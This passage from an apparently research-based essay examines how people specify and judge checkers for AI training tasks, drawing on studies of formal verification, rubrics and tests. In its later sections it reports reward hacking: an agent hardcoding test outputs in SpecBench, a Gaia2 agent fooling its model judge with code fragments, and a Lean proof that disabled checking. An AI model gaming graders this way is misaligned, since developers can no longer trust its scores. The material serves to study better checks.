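The proof assumed a reliable network, but the code around the verified part sent messages in a way that could deliver the same one twice. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the software met its specification, but the domain knowledge was false. Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code are of this kind. Verdi's code, for example, assumed that a single network read would always return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one.

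The zero in the last row, for protocol faults, is as important as the 16. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. Mature systems without proofs have many such faults. The proofs evidently removed the kind of error they covered, and the remaining errors were in the specification, the tools and the connecting code. Those parts are typically only a few hundred lines each, in programs of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

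Fonseca and colleagues studied a small sample of 16 bugs in three research prototypes, and they warn that they may have missed faults in other components because they concentrated on source code. The developers had confirmed or fixed nearly all the bugs. Fonseca and colleagues then built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16, but they designed the tools after finding the bugs, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the tools would catch.

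In Tan's training experiments with Dafny, too, the errors lay in the specifications and not in the verifier.

### Whether people can read a formal specification

If the remaining errors are in the specification, a careful reader might catch them before anyone uses it. Fonseca and colleagues describe this as one of the purposes of a specification, since it is often shorter and simpler than the program and developers can gain confidence in it by inspecting it manually. Two experiments suggest that this confidence is often misplaced.

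Both concern temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events. It adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Suppose an engineer wants a fire door to open whenever the alarm sounds, either at once or later. Two formulas might seem to express this:

- always, if the alarm sounds, the door eventually opens;
- if the alarm eventually sounds, the door eventually opens.

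On Monday the door opens at 9:00 for a delivery and closes again. The alarm sounds at 9:05, and the door stays shut. The first formula is false that day, as it should be, but the second is true because the alarm sounded and the door opened, each at some time. A reader glancing at them may well think they mean the same thing.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge whether sets of such formulas would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones.

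A tendency to approve makes a review less useful for finding faults. Suppose 30 of 100 specifications are faulty, and reviewers approve 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. They approve 56 sound specifications and 18 faulty ones, so 24% of the approved specifications are faulty, compared with 30% before the review. They also reject 14 sound ones.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied over two years how researchers and students misunderstand linear temporal logic. They tested whether people could translate a formula into English, translate an English sentence into a formula, and decide whether a formula is true of a particular sequence of events. Most errors occurred when people translated English into formulas, which is what writing a specification requires.

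Temporal logic is harder to read than most checkers, and few people who write training tasks use it. Almost anyone can read an ordinary unit test, which states one input and one output, so the experiments apply most directly to checkers that state general rules. Simpler rules can also mislead readers, as they misled the experts who approved Lahiri's one-way "common elements" specification.

### How much of this applies to checkers for training

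None of these studies concerns training a model, so their relevance depends on how similar the work is. One test of that similarity is the repair of SWE-bench Pro, where most of the defects lay either in the grading set-up and environment or in instructions that didn't match the tests. These groups look like Lutz's two leading causes, misunderstood interfaces and documents that differ from the real requirements. The match is loose, since a grading script that runs too many tests isn't quite what Lutz meant by a misunderstood interface. Still, most of the defects had similar causes, even though the repair came 30 years later and involved different software and aims.

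Writing a checker may be harder in one respect than writing requirements for a spacecraft, because the people who know what they want are harder to reach. The rover engineers could ask the colleague who designed the motor, but someone who turns an old software repair into a training task usually can't ask the software's maintainer. Even people who are available may not have fixed criteria, since they can change their standards as they see more examples.

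A more important difference is who works from the specification. Programmers don't treat a requirements document as a complete list of what they must do. A programmer who reads the one-way "common elements" specification understands what it is for and writes a function that finds the common elements. The gap does no harm, and perhaps nobody notices it. This may be how many of the NaPiRE companies delivered working software from incomplete requirements. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because a function that always returns an empty list earns the same reward as a correct one. A document that was good enough for a cooperative programmer can therefore be a bad checker.

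This argument is weaker if the model already behaves like a cooperative programmer. That may be why weak tests did so little measurable harm in Zhang's experiment, though a stronger model might find more of the gaps. Fonseca and colleagues' results also show that a specification can fail without any optimisation against it, for example when a network happens to deliver a message twice.

The best reason to expect checkers to be easier to get right than spacecraft software is that their authors can try them out. Lutz and Mikulski's studies found that people discovered requirements by running the system, and running a spacecraft is slow and expensive. A task author can run a checker on several hundred attempts, look at the results, and correct it the same day. Correcting a checker is also easier because the author can just change the test. Some spacecraft projects handled a new requirement by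 telling operators to avoid a situation, because changing the flight software was costly and risky, even though operators sometimes forget procedures.

How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices the fault. Engineers file anomaly reports when something surprises them. A checker that rejects correct work can cause the same kind of surprise, because a capable model fails a task that looks easy, and someone may investigate. But when a checker accepts wrong work, the attempt passes, and nobody notices the fault unless they read the passing attempts, however many times the checker runs. Yao and colleagues' added tests caught far more faulty attempts when the model writing the tests had first read a few attempts.

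Many training tasks are also much smaller than a spacecraft. The median task takes one sentence to state, involves no hardware, and has one author, so most of Lutz's interface faults couldn't occur in it. The history of requirements engineering is weak evidence of how hard such a task is to specify. It is better evidence for tasks in which a model works across several applications or changes a large program that other people maintain.

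Small tasks are difficult for a different reason, because developers need so many of them. A spacecraft project writes one set of requirements and spends years on it. A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, which at $100 an hour pays for 2 to 20 hours of work on the instruction, environment and checker combined. Lack of time was the most common explanation for requirements problems in NaPiRE, and it is likely to be a problem here too.

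The engineers in Lutz's study lacked information about how the hardware behaved and what other teams were assuming, rather than people who could write precisely. Lutz did recommend formal notations, and imprecise specifications were more than twice as likely to lie behind safety-related functional faults as behind others. But four of her six guidelines concern finding and sharing knowledge: studying the interfaces, identifying hazards early, letting teams talk informally, and telling developers and testers when requirements change. By analogy, a developer who wants better checkers for accounting tasks may gain more from an accountant who has seen errors in many sets of books than from an expert at writing tests, provided the developer and accountant work together.

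## Specifying compared with judging in studies of people

Spacecraft engineers discovered many requirements only by watching their software run. If people who write checkers also learn what they want by looking at answers, specifying may not be a separate skill from judging. The skills would be separate if people could finish a specification before seeing any answers, or if people who judge answers well were poor at specifying them, and the reverse. Several small studies examine whether people can write criteria in advance, but there is far less evidence on how well the same people do both jobs.

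### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The user writes criteria or accepts ones that GPT-4 suggests, and GPT-4 turns each criterion into several candidate checks. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

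Nine practitioners who had already built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. The researchers supplied a task in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

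Some participants added a criterion when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first marked an output as bad if even one name wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three would fail a check written at the start of the session and pass one written at the end.

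Two participants read the rule against hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while the other wanted it there without the symbol. EvalGen generated the same check for both, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. The first settled on the stricter reading only after grading several outputs.

The marks weren't a stable standard either. To stay consistent with earlier marks, one participant twice marked an output as bad though they didn't believe it was. Several didn't trust their own marks on criteria such as word count, which a program can check better than a person.

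The nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study worked briefly on someone else's task, so their criteria may have drifted more than those of an accountant who has checked invoices for 20 years. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour, but the study was too short to test this.

The researchers also tested EvalGen without the practitioners. Two of them graded all 184 outputs from two applications. For each application, the team chose the criteria and gave EvalGen 16 of the grades. The resulting checks caught 33% of the bad summaries of calls between doctors and patients. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones. The team could grade the outputs, but the checks reproduced those grades poorly. Some of the errors may be due to GPT-4, which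 wrote the checks.

### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, deliberately separated the two stages. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three models' answers. Five language models went through the same two stages.

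The experts could specify a good deal in advance. Dietitians used the prompt alone to set protein minimums and limits on added sugar, and to work out acceptable calorie deficits for weight loss. Teachers named the solution strategies a hint should mention. So people can know some of what they want before they see an answer, even when their criteria later drift.

Seeing answers affected the experts' choice of subjects more than the amount they wrote. The table gives the average number of criteria the dietitians wrote for some of the subjects they covered.

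| Subject of the criteria | From the prompt alone | After reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real drift or closer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They find cases of both.

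One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. Another of her criteria ruled out diets such as ketogenic eating and intermittent fasting. She would presumably have objected to the paleo diet beforehand if asked, so the answer seems to have revealed a missing rule rather than changed her standards. A checker built from her list without the new rule would have accepted the bad advice.

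Other additions seem more like reactions to particular answers. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts, lay people and models all began writing criteria about features that the three answers happened to have, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. A checker with many such criteria could reject a good answer that takes a different form.

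To tell the two apart, researchers could show two groups of dietitians different answers to the same prompt, then ask each group whether it accepts the criteria the other added. If both groups accept a criterion, the answers probably reminded people of something they already believed. Szymanski and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they didn't measure whether the earlier or later criteria led to more reliable scores. They recommend that experts first write criteria from the prompt, so that no particular answer narrows their thinking, and then review answers if the budget allows.

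Their participants also often knew that they liked or disliked something in an answer but couldn't write a rule that captured it. This is some evidence that specifying requires something that judging doesn't, although nobody checked whether the participants' reactions were right.

### Specifying by judging examples

TiCoder, the system that asks users to approve or reject sample outputs, avoids part of this difficulty because the user never has to state a rule. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses the samples. Suppose a user asks for a median function and the model writes eight programs. For the list 4, 1, 3, 2, the two correct programs return 2.5. Five sort the list and return 3, the upper of the two middle numbers. One doesn't sort the list and returns 2, the average of the 1 and the 3 in the middle.

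1. The model also proposes tests, and TiCoder runs every program on every test. Some proposed tests have the wrong expected output.
2. TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the programs, dividing the smaller group by the larger. All eight programs pass "the median of 1, 2, 3 is 2", so that test scores 0. Two pass "the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 2.5" and six fail, for a score of 0.33. Five pass "the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 3" and three fail, for a score of 0.6.
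3. The user sees the test with the highest score and has to say whether it is right. It isn't, so TiCoder discards the five programs that pass it.
4. Among the three programs left, "the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 2.5" now scores 0.5. The user approves it, and TiCoder discards the program that forgot to sort.

After two verdicts, only the correct programs remain, and the user has an approved test to keep. The user can also mark a test as undefined, such as a test that takes the median of an empty list. The most useful first question was a test with a wrong answer, because it split the programs most evenly.

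The user has specified part of the program's intended behaviour by judging two concrete cases. The method depends on disagreement between the programs. If all eight returned the upper middle number, no test would distinguish them, and TiCoder would have no basis for choosing an even-length list to show the user.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri, one of the researchers, later described them all as professional developers. Each participant completed three tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, using a different assistant for each. The model had written four faulty programs for each task, and the researchers added a correct one.

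One assistant showed all five programs without any tests. Another asked the participant to approve or reject two tests, then removed the programs that conflicted with the replies. A third showed the same test inputs but asked the participant to supply the expected outputs. Participants then had to say which program was correct, or that none was.

| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
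|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Each figure is based on at most 15 attempts at problems meant for beginners. Participants who had tests also had fewer programs left to compare, which by itself makes the choice easier.

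Supplying an output is a small act of specifying, and participants did worse at it than at judging a proposed output. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every participant who saw 0 proposed approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer gave 3, apparently overlooking that counting starts at 0. The proposal may have helped by giving away the answer, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not have noticed the error if TiCoder had proposed 3.

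In another task, however, the tool proposed that "Hello_world" counts as lowercase words joined by an underscore. Every participant asked to approve or reject this rejected it, while one of the five asked to supply the answer got it wrong.

Simulated users gave the opposite result in a larger experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues. Each problem's reference solution replied in place of a person, so the replies were always right. For one model, text-davinci-003, the share of MBPP problems with a correct first suggestion rose from 49.2% to 68.0% after one approval or rejection, and to 77.0% if the simulated user also corrected a wrong output. A correct output gives the system more information than a yes or no. With real people, errors seem to have outweighed that benefit, although the study doesn't report the gap between 84% and 64% as significant.

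### How well people judge answers

The 40% result supports the claim that judging is the harder skill. Participants had up to 15 minutes and could run the programs, which were short. In the first task, three of the four people who failed to find the correct program had the assistant without tests, and each of the three picked a different wrong one. Two of them wrote their own tests, but none exposed the fault. Time spent and correctness were almost uncorrelated across the study (0.016). Participants using the assistant without tests still rated their confidence at 13.5 out of 20 on average.

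Judging a program without a test means finding an input on which it fails, which is also much of the work of writing a test. TiCoder found inputs for the participants, who then only had to decide the right output for one small input. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from people not having to search for inputs that expose errors.

People also use the wrong evidence when an answer reads well. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who relied on surface features of language models' answers. They were more satisfied with longer answers that had more references, even when the content was doubtful. They merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and their standards shifted between rounds. Sometimes they gave the same score for different reasons, so matching scores didn't prove that they had noticed the same thing.

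Better models might make this worse, because their mistakes appear in answers that otherwise look right. Lahiri argues that errors in AI-written code are harder to spot than errors in handwritten code, because the code looks right and often passes a few tests, but he gives no measurement. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, which is consistent with his argument but concerns automatic checks, not human readers. A direct test would give the same reviewers wrong answers from weaker and stronger models and count how many they miss.

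Experts may disagree with their own earlier judgments. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had seven ideas, and both rounds included the same human-written proposal, which participants didn't know would return. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10.

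The reliability of the overall score for the repeated idea was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. One person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise. But the importance of each quality to the overall score stayed stable between the two rounds. The researchers also stated beforehand how much each quality mattered to them. Zhang, Wang and Chen applied these weights to the researchers' ratings, and the result strongly predicted the researchers' overall scores.

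These experts may have been better at specifying what matters than at judging particular ideas, but the comparison is uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured the stability of the weights across the whole group, where individual noise averages out, but measured the reliability of the scores person by person. The group's average score for the repeated idea didn't change significantly either. Giving originality a high weight is also much easier than deciding whether an idea is original, and a checker has to do both.

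A good specification can make judging easier. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studies language models grading written answers and argues that without a rubric "grading turns back into answering", because the grader has to work out the answer. When the graders had only the official answer, without detailed criteria, their reliability was 0.888, against 0.880 with the full rubric. Someone who knows the answer can give a weaker grader most of what it needs by writing the answer down. The graders were models, so the result may not hold for people, and a comparison with no rubric at all used different questions.

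### What an experiment on both skills would need

No known experiment has had the same experts write checkers for some tasks and judge answers to others, with an independent standard to score both. A fair one would have to give both jobs equal time and measure how many wrong answers each accepts and how many right answers each rejects. It would also have to separate errors in a rubric from errors in applying it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade open-ended legal answers, similarly recommends testing separately whether a model-written rubric measures the right things, whether the grader applies it correctly, and whether final grades improve.

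TiCoder's study is the closest available comparison, because every participant both judged proposed outputs and supplied their own, though on different tasks. The results favour judging over specifying when someone else has already chosen the case, but judging with no cases to look at did worst of all. We can't rank the two skills in general from these results, and the functions were only a few lines long.

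### A change in when and what people judge

These studies give little reason to treat specifying as a skill that replaces judging. The practitioners who used EvalGen worked out their criteria by grading. The dietitians wrote many of theirs in advance, but noticed that they had left out the paleo diet only after seeing a bad answer. TiCoder's users specified programs only by judging cases.

The claim that human work has moved from judging to specifying is therefore better understood as a claim about what people judge and when. People who write a checker judge expected outputs, criteria and sample attempts, mostly before the main training run, instead of comparing answers the model has given.

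Each of these judgments then has more influence. Suppose a task author makes the same mistake as half of the participants who had to supply an output, and writes a test requiring 3 as the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6. Every correct function will fail that test, however often the model tries. A rater who made the same mistake would misjudge only the answers they read, and other raters might outvote them. The author can correct the test with one edit, but only after someone looks at a rejected function and recognises that it was right.

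## Checking long and open-ended tasks

The programs in the studies of people were only a few lines long. Developers also want models to do work that takes a skilled person days, such as building a database or a website, and such work is harder to specify.

Suppose the task is to write a small database program. The checker's author has to decide what each command should do and what should happen when a user combines commands. Four commands make 6 pairs, and 20 commands make 190. If the author has a 99% chance of handling each requirement correctly, and mistakes are independent, the checker has a 90% chance of having no mistakes with 10 requirements, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300.

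A larger task also has more acceptable solutions. Two correct median functions return the same numbers, but two good databases will differ in their file layouts, error messages and internal functions, and a test that depends on one of those choices rejects good programs that made a different one. The person who writes a larger task also leaves more requirements unstated. Someone who asks for a database may not think to say that it should keep its data after a power cut.

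### What happens to requirements the reward omits

An omitted requirement does no harm if the system meets it anyway. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when a system will neglect it. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, but the reward covers only some of them. The features share limited resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. A system that keeps increasing its reward will then take resources from the omitted features until they reach their lowest possible level.

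In the following example, a model divides 12 units of effort among a program's correctness, speed and readability. Each feature is worth 0 points at one unit of effort, and each doubling of effort adds a point. The reward counts only correctness and speed.

| Correctness | Speed | Readability | Reward | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
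| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.875 | 5.875 | 0.25 | 5.11 | 3.11 |
| 5.97 | 5.97 | 0.06 | 5.15 | 1.15 |

At the start, half the effort is unused, so the reward and the value to the person rise together. Once all the effort is in use, spending more on correctness and speed means spending less on readability. The reward keeps rising slowly, but the value to the person falls below its starting level.

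This result holds only if the reward omits something the person values, the features compete, and optimisation continues after the spare resources run out. The size of the loss also depends on how much harm neglect can do. Here each halving of readability subtracts a full point, no matter how little is left. If the value of unreadable code could not fall below zero, the person would lose less.

The features of real work don't always compete. Clear code, for example, is more likely to be correct. Features are more likely to compete when an attempt has a strict limit on time or length. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that a person who can update the reward as the system goes along does better than one who sets it once.

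*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to employment contracts. No contract covers every case, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of what matters. Contracts still work because law, custom and shared understanding fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes may knock it over.

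On this view, a longer specification helps, but the system also needs some of the worker's background understanding. Language models learn much of this from text. The comparison doesn't show whether they keep acting on it when training rewards them only for meeting the specification.

### How the gap grows with program size

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far programs that pass their tests fall short of the full specification. Its 30 programming tasks range in size from a program that reads a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000 lines.

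1. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. Each visible test covers one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows.
2. The agent writes the program, runs the visible tests and revises its code over many rounds.
3. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine the same features, for instance in a single query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. These tests add no requirements to the specification, and the reference solution passes both sets.
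4. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every code size. The paper's abstract reports that the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad runs. The average gap also grew. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size predicts the gap only roughly, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

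The number of visible tests may explain part of the trend. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average and those over 25,000 had 54. The reference solutions for the longer tasks were about nine times as long, so each test had far more code to cover. Real projects may well have this problem, but it depends on how much testing the author did as well as on the length of the task.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on writing a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help when the agent can combine the features but lacks the signal to do so, and may not help when the combination itself is hard to build.

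They call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but most of it came from programs that looked like honest, incomplete work. In one case, an agent wrote separate code for each database command. Its program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join.

Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. In one run, an agent wrote a working 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

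In SpecBench, the agents could read the visible tests and revise their code against them, but the models weren't trained. The compiler run still resembles training in one respect, because selecting by score yielded the worse program.

People can leave the same kind of gap when they supervise the work. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a widely used collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The collection its developers had relied on contains only valid programs, so it did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

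### Rubrics bring judgment back

Tests can't settle whether a web page looks good or a report is persuasive, so developers usually turn to rubrics. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* describes a typical design, which used a checklist of about 26 items for each of 671 web design tasks. About 38% of the items covered what the page does, 19% its content, and the rest its appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. A model scored each page against its checklist, using the page's code and screenshots.

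Criteria differ in how much judgment they leave to the model applying them. "The menu closes when the user clicks outside it" leaves little to decide, while "the layout looks balanced" leaves almost everything. The vaguer the criterion, the more that model resembles an RLHF reward model, except that people can read and change the criteria.

The Qwen Team compared the model's rubric scores with people's verdicts. Ranking eight models by average score put about 24 or 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order as people did. But the scores agreed with people on only 34–41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides many individual errors, but training depends on the individual verdicts.

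A judge that sees only code and screenshots also misses anything that happens when someone uses the page. The team therefore built an interactive judge. One model plans a series of clicks, key presses and form entries, a program carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores recordings of the result against the rubric. This judge also reads the code.

The team trained a model with each kind of judge. With the judges that didn't use the page, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. These results come from training curves for the team's own models. In a separate experiment, the team used the interactive judge to pick training examples from groups of four, and a model's score on an internal benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84.

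To check programs built only from a written description, the team used an evaluating agent that turns the description into a checklist, tests the program and gives an overall score. They compared its scores with the results of existing test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task. Early versions of the agent judged code by reading it instead of running it, fixed bugs before scoring the program, or made excuses for tests the program failed.

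Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%. A longer version, with exhaustive lists of prohibited commands, lowered it to 59.6%. A more detailed specification can therefore make a checker worse if the model applying it can't follow all the rules. With the best instructions, the agent's overall score correlated slightly better with the test results than the share of checklist items passed did (0.60 against 0.56). In three earlier versions, the checklist did better.

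The team also used human judgements from 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant. A model labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. A model trained to favour approved work and avoid rejected work scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained to imitate all the work equally. Nobody had to specify these tasks in advance, because the engineers judged the answers as they worked.

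### A model that learned to fool its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that limits how much a model has to judge. The tasks run on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the user asks the agent to get a streaming password from their mother and send it to their father as soon as it arrives.

The task's author records the shortest series of actions that solves the task, counting only actions that change something, such as sending a message. The agent can read and search as much as it likes. The checker then compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones:

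- details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly;
- a model judges whether the text of a message is equivalent to the recorded text;
- an action that depends on another must come after it, while independent actions can come in any order;
- if the task sets a time for an action, the agent must act within a short window around it.

On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the checker accepted 95% of the correct ones, and 99% of those it accepted were correct. When a model judged the whole attempt at once, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. Part of the improvement came from using simple comparisons instead of a model for the questions they could answer.

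The checker accepts only one set of actions as correct, so an agent that sends the correct message through the Messages app fails if the task's author used Chats. Task authors therefore have to word each task so that only one choice is reasonable.

When the researchers used an early version as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit its reliance on a model judge in search tasks. The only action to check in these tasks is the final message to the user, so the score depended almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex fragments of code. The judge accepted one message that was supposed to name the user's most frequent contact but contained convoluted conditional instructions and no name.

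Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on the style of the message, and they report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. They could write this check only after seeing what the model was doing. It works against messages that look strange, but it would probably not catch a wrong answer in ordinary prose. The 99% figure is also weak evidence about training, because the 450 attempts came from agents running the benchmark, and a model trained against the checker will drift towards answers the judge wrongly accepts.

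### Whether a fixed check can last

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. They say a good check must be practical to run throughout training, reflect what the user wants, and hold up as the model optimises against it. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers cover what users want well and are hard to exploit, but there are too many attempts for them to read.

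The team also considers a check worn out once every attempt passes, but that isn't necessarily a fault in the check. If the checker is correct, the model has learned the task, and the developer needs harder tasks, not a different checker. The idea that checks wear out is more interesting as a claim about models exploiting them.

Some evidence supports this. Zhang cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) that models exploit rubrics more as training continues. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which also involved no training, had agents speed up code for graphics chips over 100 rounds and scored each piece of code in isolation. The gap between success on that score and success inside a complete program grew from 26.4 points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100.

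Other results suggest the opposite. In Zhang's own experiment with small models, the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow. In SpecBench, models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had smaller gaps, though no model's gap was zero. A stronger model is better at exploiting a check, as Rajan's attacks showed, but it is also better at doing the work properly. Training strengthens whichever ability earns reward more reliably.

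How long a check lasts also depends on what it checks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack four recent benchmarks. The model tried each task once with only the information an ordinary agent gets and at least once with the tests visible.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | changes to existing software | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | long programming tasks | 112 | 9 |
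| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | work through a command line | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific computing | 67 | 1 |

The science tasks require results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. A more persistent attacker also failed on every one of these tasks it finished. Attackers look for shortcuts, so Rajan also tested the graders directly. He took the reference solutions' outputs for 40 tasks and altered them in 780 ways, for example by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Thirty-five graders accepted no clearly wrong output, and he repaired four of the other five. The last grader accepts a map in which every value is 1.34 times too large. Fixing it requires a specialist to decide how far a legitimate method's results may be from the true values.

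These graders seem to resist attack because a long piece of scientific work can end in a few numbers that a program can compare with known ones. The amount of work matters less here than how much of its value appears in the result. The evidence is limited because the persistent attacker had one attempt of up to an hour per task, while a model in training might make hundreds of attempts.

Even formal proof checking can be exploited if a submission can change how the checker runs. In one of the two hackable Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks, the attacker submitted a Lean proof containing a custom command that switched off part of Lean's checking, and the grader accepted it. The attack worked because the task's set-up allowed this command, even though Lean's rules of logic were sound.

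The thesis therefore does not hold for every task. It fits best where the check is a model's judgment or a small set of tests for a large program. A developer who can measure the result directly may have to fix the grader once or twice and can then leave it alone.

### Splitting a long task into parts

A developer can also divide a long task into parts and check each one, which gives the model more to learn from. If a task has five parts and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about 3% of the time, so a single pass or fail at the end rarely gives it useful feedback. Scoring each part gives it useful feedback on nearly every attempt.

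When a task takes several turns, Gaia2's checker can similarly check the agent's actions at the end of each turn and start the next only if they were right. In the password example, the user's request to forward the mother's reply arrives only after the agent has asked her. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* also divides its programming tasks into steps with separate tests.

However, every part can pass its check while the whole fails. SpecBench's visible tests each check one feature, and the database program that passed all of them failed most of the queries that combined features. Someone has to specify both what each part does and how the parts fit together. Misunderstandings about how parts fit together were also a leading cause of the spacecraft errors that Lutz studied.

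Dividing a task can also rule out good solutions. If each step of a database project has its own tests, a program that stores its data differently than the test writer planned may fail the second step even though it would have worked in the end. Gaia2 limits this problem by checking only actions that change something and by requiring an order only where one action depends on another. Gaia2 also reports that scenarios combining three or more of the tested abilities became unnatural and gave no clear signal of what had gone wrong, so most of its scenarios are built around a single ability.

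## The industry that builds tasks and environments

AI laboratories build some of their training tasks and environments themselves and buy the rest. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Buyers and suppliers keep most contracts private, so the fullest account of the market is Barber and Denain's January 2026 article, for which they interviewed 18 people.

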